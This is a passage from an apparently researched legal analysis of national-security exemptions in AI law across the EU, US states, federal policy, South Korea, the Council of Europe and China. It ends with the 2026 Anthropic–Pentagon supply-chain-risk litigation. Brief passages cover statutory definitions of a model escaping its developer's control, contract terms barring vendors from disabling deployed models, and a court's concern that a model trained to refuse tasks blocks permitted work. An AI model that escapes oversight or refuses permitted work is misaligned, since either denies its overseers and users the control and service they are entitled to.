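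The Act covers police work but not intelligence work, and the Court's 2020 judgment provides a test for distinguishing them. Under that test, national security covers preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially those that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

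A threat to national security differs from ordinary threats to public security in its nature, its seriousness and the particular circumstances behind it. The general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances or serious, even very serious, crime is a matter of public security. A threat to national security must also be genuine and either present or foreseeable. A specific warning of an attack on a summit next week would meet this test, but the knowledge that a country always has some violent extremists would not.

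Vogiatzoglou shows why this is difficult to apply to software. EU legislation defines public security in similar terms, as protection against serious threats to the fundamental interests of society, including the survival of the population. The difference is therefore largely one of seriousness and timing, and the Court has not said when a foreseeable threat becomes a general one.

The Court also devised its test to decide when a government may order companies to keep everyone's communications data. A judge can apply it to one order at one moment, with evidence about a particular threat. But a company must decide whether the Act applies before it sells a product, when nobody knows what threats its customers will face. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law makes the same point with the example of a drug-gang investigation and a bomb-threat investigation, for which a developer would supply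 the same system.

The company can get around this by looking at the customer's legal task instead of the threat. A contract that limits a tool to an intelligence service's statutory work is fairly good evidence of an exclusive purpose. But the seller controls only the contract, not how the customer uses the tool. The Center gives the example of Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Its official purpose was national security, but government agencies also used it in the name of law enforcement, and abused it there too.

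### What other law still covers

Defenders of the exclusion argue that armies and intelligence services are already subject to law. Their case is strongest for weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. Constantino and van der Linden list the treaties involved, from the Hague Regulations of 1907 to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their protocols. The first protocol also obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. A law written for chatbots and hiring tools would add little to these rules, and market-surveillance authorities would be poorly suited to inspecting missiles.

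Constantino and van der Linden doubt, however, that humanitarian law works well in practice. Courts usually enforce it years later, if at all, and AI makes it harder to tell who was responsible for an attack. Humanitarian law also does not apply to most of what the second half of the exclusion covers, since an intelligence service that searches its own citizens' messages in peacetime is not fighting an armed conflict.

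National law is the main safeguard for the excluded uses, and it varies by country. The Dutch intelligence act of 2017 requires the services to ensure that their data are accurate and complete and that their algorithmic models are reliable. Constantino and van der Linden compare this with the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy, and accept that the Dutch act may make further regulation unnecessary for the Netherlands. But they also raise the problem of countries whose services have a record of questionable practices. This is a strong objection, because the exclusion removes a common minimum everywhere, including in the countries with the weakest national rules, where it matters most.

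Data protection law, which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves intact, still covers some of the excluded uses. The General Data Protection Regulation also excludes national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's 2020 reasoning limits that exclusion. On her reading, EU data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights apply to the processing if an internet provider or the police first collected the data. Her argument is stronger for data protection law than for the AI Act, because the Court was interpreting privacy law. Data protection law protects people less when internet providers play no part in the collection, and not at all when a tool analyses ship movements or pictures of buildings without identifying anyone. It also doesn't require a provider to test a system for resistance to cyberattacks in general.

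The last reassurance is that companies may have little commercial reason to use the exclusion. According to Vogiatzoglou, a company with both police and intelligence customers would need two versions of its system, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't. She suspects that building a second version just to avoid the Act would not be profitable, so the exclusion may matter more as a display of governments' power than in practice. But the company could sell the compliant version to both customers. It would want a second version only if compliance made the system worse for the intelligence service, for example because the service wanted functions that Article 5 prohibits.

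This estimate dates from 2024, and demand has changed since then. The Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* describes letting member states raise up to €800 billion in additional defence spending over four years. Only part of that will go to software, but larger defence budgets make it easier for a company to survive on defence sales alone. Such a company has no civilian version to share its costs, and it never has to meet the Act's requirements.

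### Military systems that reach civilian life

Critics of the exclusion worry about these companies' products in particular. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights network EDRi, who argues that checking a system only when it enters the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that military data may be classified, or collected without consent, and so fail the standards for civilian systems. In the hospital example, a tool trained on reports about foreign soldiers would be used to rank Belgian patients.

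Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argues that military AI does have rules, because defence customers impose procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This is a fair response to the claim that nobody tests these systems, but it does little to address the problem of civilian reuse. An army tests whether a system does the army's job, so a hospital could learn very little from the army's certification about how the system would work with patients.

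The EU itself funds some of this work through the European Defence Fund, which supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on handling cyber incidents in military networks. The Spanish company Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN and also sells an AI product aimed at both defence and civil infrastructure. Besliu reports no case in which technology from either project reached a civilian product. But no EU institution has the authority to track the systems after the projects end, so such a transfer could go unnoticed.

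During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed a narrower clause, which EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and several other organisations supported. It would have excluded only operations that military forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and left national-security uses subject to any other EU law that applied to them. The Center argued that the Act's requirements are basic, mostly that a system should be accurate, robust and secure and should do what its specification says. An intelligence service has as much reason as a hospital to want those qualities, but less reason to want the accompanying paperwork, registration and outside inspection, and its government has little wish to let another authority see how its services work.

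### The position in December 2026

The July 2026 amendments mainly changed other parts of the Act and added two prohibited practices. The Commission's most detailed explanation of the exclusion is still in its February 2025 guidelines, which formally concern only the prohibited practices and do not bind the courts. In March 2026 Besliu was still calling on Brussels to clarify how the civilian rules relate to defence.

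The Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* encourages defence companies to use the Act's regulatory sandboxes to develop and test high-risk systems relevant to military purposes under an authority's supervision. A system with an exclusively military purpose would not need a sandbox, so the advice makes sense only if the Commission expects many of these products to have civilian uses as well.

No court appears to have ruled on Article 2(3). Courts have had few occasions to do so while the high-risk duties are postponed. The prohibitions do apply, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action. A person arrested by police on the basis of a dual-use tool's output could bring the first case, and the national court could then ask the Court of Justice what "exclusively" means.

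## National-security exemptions in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, so it has no clause like Article 2(3) exempting military work. An American developer that sells to the Pentagon works under state laws written mainly to address civilian harm, court doctrines that protect government suppliers, and rules that the executive branch writes for itself and can change without Congress.

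### Federal contracts under state law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, impose similar duties on frontier developers. Many of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

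All three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms. A developer therefore doesn't have to assess whether the air force might kill 50 people by using its model in a lawful strike. Unlawful strikes aren't excluded, but to treat a strike as unlawful, the developer would have to conclude that its customer was breaking the law of war, usually without seeing how the customer used the model.

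Some military accidents still fall under these laws. Developers must report critical safety incidents, which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. That part of the definition doesn't refer to catastrophic risk, so the federal exclusion doesn't apply to it. If operators lost control of a model steering army supply trucks and a soldier died as a result, the developer would have to report it to California within 15 days.

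Only California deals expressly with federal contracts. Under section 5(d) of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. For example, if an intelligence agency's contract forbids the developer to tell outsiders about any incident, the developer can't obey both that term and the 15-day reporting rule, so the rule does not apply to that contract. The developer must still publish its safety framework and report incidents that involve other customers.

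SB 53 doesn't define a strict conflict. Suppose a developer's framework promises to cut off any customer that removes certain safeguards, while its Pentagon contract forbids it to cut off the Pentagon. The act requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the act and the contract seem to conflict. But the developer could amend the framework to exempt government customers, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and then obey both. A court that gave weight to the word "strictly" might expect the developer to do this, and the public would then at least learn of the exemption.

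Section 5(d) invites avoision, because a developer and an agency can agree on terms that displace a state law without asking Congress or California. The exemption applies to the whole act, including its protection for employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, so a broad secrecy term might limit what those employees may disclose. However, the clause mentions only contracts between a federal body and the developer. If the Pentagon buys the model through a cloud provider or software company, the developer's contract is with that company, so Section 5(d) doesn't literally apply. Federal secrecy law would still override the act for classified information, because Section 5(e) exempts whatever federal law preempts.

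New York has no such clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE Act's amended text, exempts only universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a research consortium. It also defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. The act would therefore impose duties on a private company that trained a frontier model for the government, but not on a federal laboratory that trained its own. It covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", so it wouldn't apply to a model that a company trained in Texas and ran only on Pentagon servers in Virginia. The act gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026),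 so the department could clarify the position of federal suppliers by regulation.

Illinois has no clause on federal contracts either, but its audit rule creates a problem for classified work. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect national security, the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. But federal law forbids showing classified information to anyone without a security clearance, so the developer would need a cleared auditor, or the audit would leave out the classified work.

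All three states let developers redact published documents to protect the "national security of the United States" if they keep the full version for five years and describe the redactions as far as secrecy permits. None exempts a model merely because the military is its only customer. Each law requires a transparency report when a developer supplies a new frontier model to a third party, even if that is only the Pentagon, though the developer could redact parts of the report.

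### Doctrines that protect federal contractors

A supplier can also rely on three federal doctrines that no AI statute mentions. Under intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or those it deals with, such as its contractors. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for workers at Hanford, a former federal plutonium site, to claim compensation for illness. The law was discriminatory because it covered only people who worked for the federal government there, directly or through contractors. Congress can allow such discrimination, but must do so clearly.

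Courts usually uphold a law that treats everyone alike, even if contractors pass its cost on to the government. The three state AI laws meet this condition because they apply to developers based on computing power and, for the main duties, revenue. A rule that required extra audits only of companies with Pentagon contracts would not meet it.

The outcome is less clear when a state regulates the federal government directly. Suppose the army uses a developer's model at Fort Drum, a base in New York, and the developer hasn't filed the disclosure statement that the RAISE Act requires of anyone operating a large frontier model in the state. In 1956 the Supreme Court held that Arkansas couldn't require a licence from a builder working on an air force base, because the state would gain a "virtual power of review" over the federal choice of contractor. New York requires information and a fee, not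 proof of competence, so a court might let it collect its penalty of $1,000 a day. A court would be much less likely to let New York stop the developer from running the model for the army.

The government contractor defence protects suppliers of military equipment from claims for damages under state law. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea, and the co-pilot drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards and the water held it shut. His father sued the manufacturer over the design. The Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if it proves three things:

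- The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Suppose a developer adapts a model to recognise enemy vehicles, the model marks an American convoy as hostile, and the families of soldiers killed as a result sue. The developer has a good defence if the army saw the error rates and set the confidence level at which the system flags a vehicle, but a poor one if the army simply bought a general-purpose model. The Court gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and said that the government then has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens.

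Machine learning makes the defence harder to use, because nobody writes a specification for how a neural network tells a truck from a tank. The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so it gives a developer no reason to look for others, whereas SB 53 and the AI Act require large developers to assess risks.

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the department concerned must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and the judge must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret. In that case, widows sued over the crash of a military aircraft, and the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. Decades later the government declassified the report, which described negligent maintenance and contained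 almost no secret information.

A supplier can't claim the privilege itself, but it can benefit when the government does. Suppose a man sues a developer because its model misread his messages and an intelligence agency then put him on a watch list. If the government claims the privilege over the model's role and the data it received, the judge must exclude that evidence. The case ends if, without it, the man can't prove his claim or the developer can't defend itself. In a similar case in 2010, a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit by five men who accused a Boeing subsidiary of planning the CIA flights that took them to be tortured.

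Neither *Boyle* nor the privilege excuses a developer from filing documents with a state. Both matter mainly in ordinary injury and privacy cases, since New York and Illinois don't let private people sue under their AI laws.

### Federal AI rules and national security systems

The main federal rules on how agencies use AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight, but exempts national security systems. OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, on buying "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" language models, also exempts these systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the memorandum to them where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

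Federal law defines a national security system by its function. The term covers systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll and personnel management. One model can therefore come under both regimes. If the army uses it to answer questions about leave, the OMB rules apply, but if an intelligence unit uses it to analyse intercepted messages, they don't. OMB can change its memoranda at any time, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the M-25-21 safeguards for a particular use.

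The general rules for national security systems are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced a Biden memorandum, NSM-25, and changed the priority from caution to speed of adoption, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). A president can issue, change or withdraw such a memorandum alone. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House promises systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. A summary by Carahsoft, which resells software to the government, also lists bans on using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, though the last ban adds little because it covers only what is already illegal.

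### Procurement terms

NSPM-11 affects suppliers mostly through their contracts. It orders the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Termination for default treats the supplier as having failed to perform, while termination for convenience lets the government end a contract without alleging fault. Terms of use were also at issue in Anthropic's litigation with the Pentagon.

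According to Carahsoft's summary, the government also wants guarantees, by contract or other means, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval. A military customer has good reason to ask for this, since a remote update could break a system in the middle of an operation. But under the same term, a developer that finds its model to be dangerous cannot switch it off until the customer agrees. In California, this kind of term could also displace SB 53.

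Other terms protect the department's information. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction in force since 8 September 2026. Providers of AI services that help write the department's proprietary software must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models, and they must let officials audit the services. People must review any AI-generated change to code critical to safety or security. The department's chief information officer approved the instruction, and a successor could presumably revise it. On 20 October the Pentagon also issued contract templates for the OMB rules on neutrality, but it is unclear from DefenseScoop's account, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, whether they cover national security systems.

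The Department of Homeland Security's Directive 139-08 covers AI in the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a revision that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, "including prohibited uses of AI". The officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, and can't waive a law or a government-wide policy. But the OMB memoranda don't apply to national security systems, so fewer government-wide policies limit the waiver there.

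### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which also notes that countries have no agreed definition of such weapons. The directive binds the department's own organisations but not the CIA, and a company that supplies a weapon has duties under it only if its contract creates them.

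The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against sudden attacks.

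Software that proposes targets for a person to approve doesn't need the senior review either, because the person selects the target. This exemption matters most for frontier developers, whose models analyse information and rarely control weapons. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a South Korean newspaper report, relays The Washington Post's claim that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* would keep the existing categories but define them more tightly, since people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's proposal would do more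 to bring general-purpose models under the directive, but it would also require reviews of much ordinary military software.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. The department's leaders can also rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. A 2023 law requires only that they notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, and Segye Ilbo reported later that month that the new version was still not public.

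A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Gallego has no power on his own to delay the update to the directive.

### Legal and safety reviews of weapons

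The United States never ratified the protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its military lawyers make these checks under Defense Department policy instead. The Secretary of Defense can change that policy, but not the law of war that the lawyers apply.

He can also change how much time they have. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. The department said the memorandum doesn't modify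 existing rules on operational use.

Hegseth's reason is fair, because a base without working defences can lose people to cheap drones while it waits for a signature. But supervised weapons that defend a base don't need the senior review, so for many of them the main checks left are the legal and safety ones. In November Hegseth issued a corrected version of recent counter-drone guidance, apparently the same memorandum (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He needed no outside approval for either version.

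No treaty on autonomous weapons fills these gaps. Anonymous sources told The Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of a UN draft during about 15 hours of closed talks in Geneva in early September 2026. According to Segye Ilbo, the changes removed requirements that such weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. The removed provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The draft wasn't binding, and governments were due to discuss in November whether to start work on a treaty.

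### South Korea, the Council of Europe and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. It also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Article 4(2) excludes AI developed and used "only" for national defence or national security, and only if a presidential decree specifies it. A company that sells one system to both the army and hospitals therefore can't use the exclusion. Under the EU's AI Act, the seller makes the first judgement about whether its product has an exclusively military purpose, whereas in South Korea the government decides this in advance by decree. This gives suppliers more certainty but lets the government widen the exclusion without parliament's approval.

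The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention binds states, which must apply it to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention. Under Article 3(2), a state is not required to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions.

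Neither paragraph contains the word "exclusively". If an interior ministry used one system for both counter-terrorism and ordinary policing, the state could exempt the counter-terrorism work but would have to apply the convention to the policing. In practice, though, the ministry could describe much of its police work as "related to" national security. Critics can cite the condition about human rights law, but it adds little enforcement because the states concerned already had those obligations.

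China reaches a similar result without mentioning the armed forces. Article 2 of its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, covers services offered "to the public" in mainland China and excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A model built for the People's Liberation Army is therefore outside the measures, as is a bank's internal assistant. If the developer also offers the model to the public, that service must meet the rules on content and training data, and services that can influence public opinion need a security assessment.

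Other Chinese laws leave military matters to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, lets the commission write the rules on military data. So a Chinese developer that sells only to the army avoids the rules for public services but remains under state control, since the National Intelligence Law also requires companies to support intelligence work.

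The table compares these provisions with the EU's exclusion. "Mixed use" means a developer supplies the same model or system to civilian customers and to military or security customers.

| Law | What is exempt | Is mixed use covered? | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Yes, for the civilian or police use | National law, the law of armed conflict and, in some cases, data protection law |
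| California SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity, and duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Yes, apart from the conflicting duties | The contract and federal secrecy law |
| New York RAISE Act | Risks from lawful federal activity | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Federal secrecy law, and immunity if the state interferes with federal work |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risks from lawful federal activity | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | The same as in New York |
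| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-26-04 | National security systems | Yes, for separate administrative systems | NSPM-11, department directives such as 3000.09, weapons reviews and contract terms |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI developed and used only for defence or national security, as specified by decree | Yes | Rules of the defence ministry and security services |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence entirely, and national-security activities if the state chooses | Yes, for activities unrelated to either | National law and international law, including human rights law |
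| China's Interim Measures | Any generative AI not offered to the public in mainland China | Yes, for the public service | Rules of the Central Military Commission, and laws on data and intelligence |

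## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because the main AI laws exclude most military work, the limits on how armed forces use a commercial model come largely from the contract. A developer that wants stricter limits than the law sets has to get the customer to accept them in the contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply chain risk, and two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

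### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

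Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. The department runs the model on networks that the company can't access, so Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, change a model already in use or switch it off. If officials had broken the terms, the company would probably have learned of it from press reports, and it could have done little more than sue or refuse to supply the next model.

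### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

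Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he thought Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably enough when a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, his main argument was that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read most of those records, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost everyone.

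Michael's main factual complaint was that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair, but a commander would have good reason to dislike an arrangement in which a mission might depend on reaching a supplier by phone.

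On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence.

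Hegseth never carried out the second threat, and it is unclear whether the Act can force a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered. The two threats are also hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangers it. In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the request.

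### The directives and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both have defence contracts, from selling Anthropic the computing power it runs on.

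The written reasons came later, in a four-page memorandum that Michael completed on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. According to the memorandum, the risk grew in steps as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role, used the press to pressure the department, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said he thought they were "very close here".

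Claude remained in use. It was reportedly used to identify targets on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran and one day after the president's order. Anthropic's restrictions did not prevent this because they covered weapons that act without a person, not software that proposes targets to a person.

Anthropic estimated that losing federal agencies and defence contractors as customers would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times what its $200 million Pentagon contract could have paid. More than a hundred business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government's power over Anthropic therefore came less from its own purchases than from its influence on other companies that sell to it.

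### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth had made two designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that they rest on separate statutes and that the company had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. The statute lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this statute, along with the two social media directives, in the federal district court in San Francisco.

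The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary procurement channels the department could have used to end the relationship. The statute's definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" where the older one refers to an adversary, and it includes the risk that the person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

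### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against both directives and the § 3252 designation. The order by Lin (2026) restored the position before 27 February but didn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers lawfully. On 27 August she granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial on facts that neither side can seriously dispute. Anthropic won four of its five claims:

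- The government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, in breach of the First Amendment.
- It had given the company no notice and no chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- The § 3252 designation and the ban on commercial dealings broke the statute and were arbitrary.
- Most of the agencies that cut off Claude on the president's order had acted unlawfully.

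She rejected the fifth claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, Anthropic's passing references to procurement statutes were not enough to prove it.

The free speech claim depended on the government's motive. Once Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. Lin thought the government had failed to prove this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Michael's memorandum also cited the company's dealings with the press as one reason. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. But that concern would have remained if Anthropic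 had accepted Hegseth's terms, and Hegseth had offered to drop the designation if it did.

The due process ruling depended on a technical mistake in the memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's witnesses explained that a deployed model is fixed, that the company has no access to it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped relying on the memorandum's claim. Lin concluded that the company could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked it first.

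She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The statute also requires the secretary to decide that less intrusive measures are unavailable and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees contained no such explanation. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change.

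The ruling against the ban on commercial dealings is very unlikely to be overturned, since the government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. The retaliation finding is easier to challenge. Anthropic's speech and its refusal concerned the same two restrictions and came in the same week, so a judge could reasonably conclude that Hegseth was reacting to the refusal rather than the speech.

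### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit took that second view. On 8 April it declined to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September a panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

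Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The majority concluded that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they held that the statutory definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

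The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation, and Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic met the definition, but this must be a mistake, because a judge who thought so would have had little reason to dissent on that point. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

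The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the two decisions are compatible on the statutes, because a supplier may fall outside a law about adversaries but within a law about any person. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since both courts apply the same First and Fifth Amendments. In August the D.C. Circuit itself had held that the Chinese company Hesai was entitled to notice before the Pentagon listed it as a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision and saw no principled difference between the two cases.

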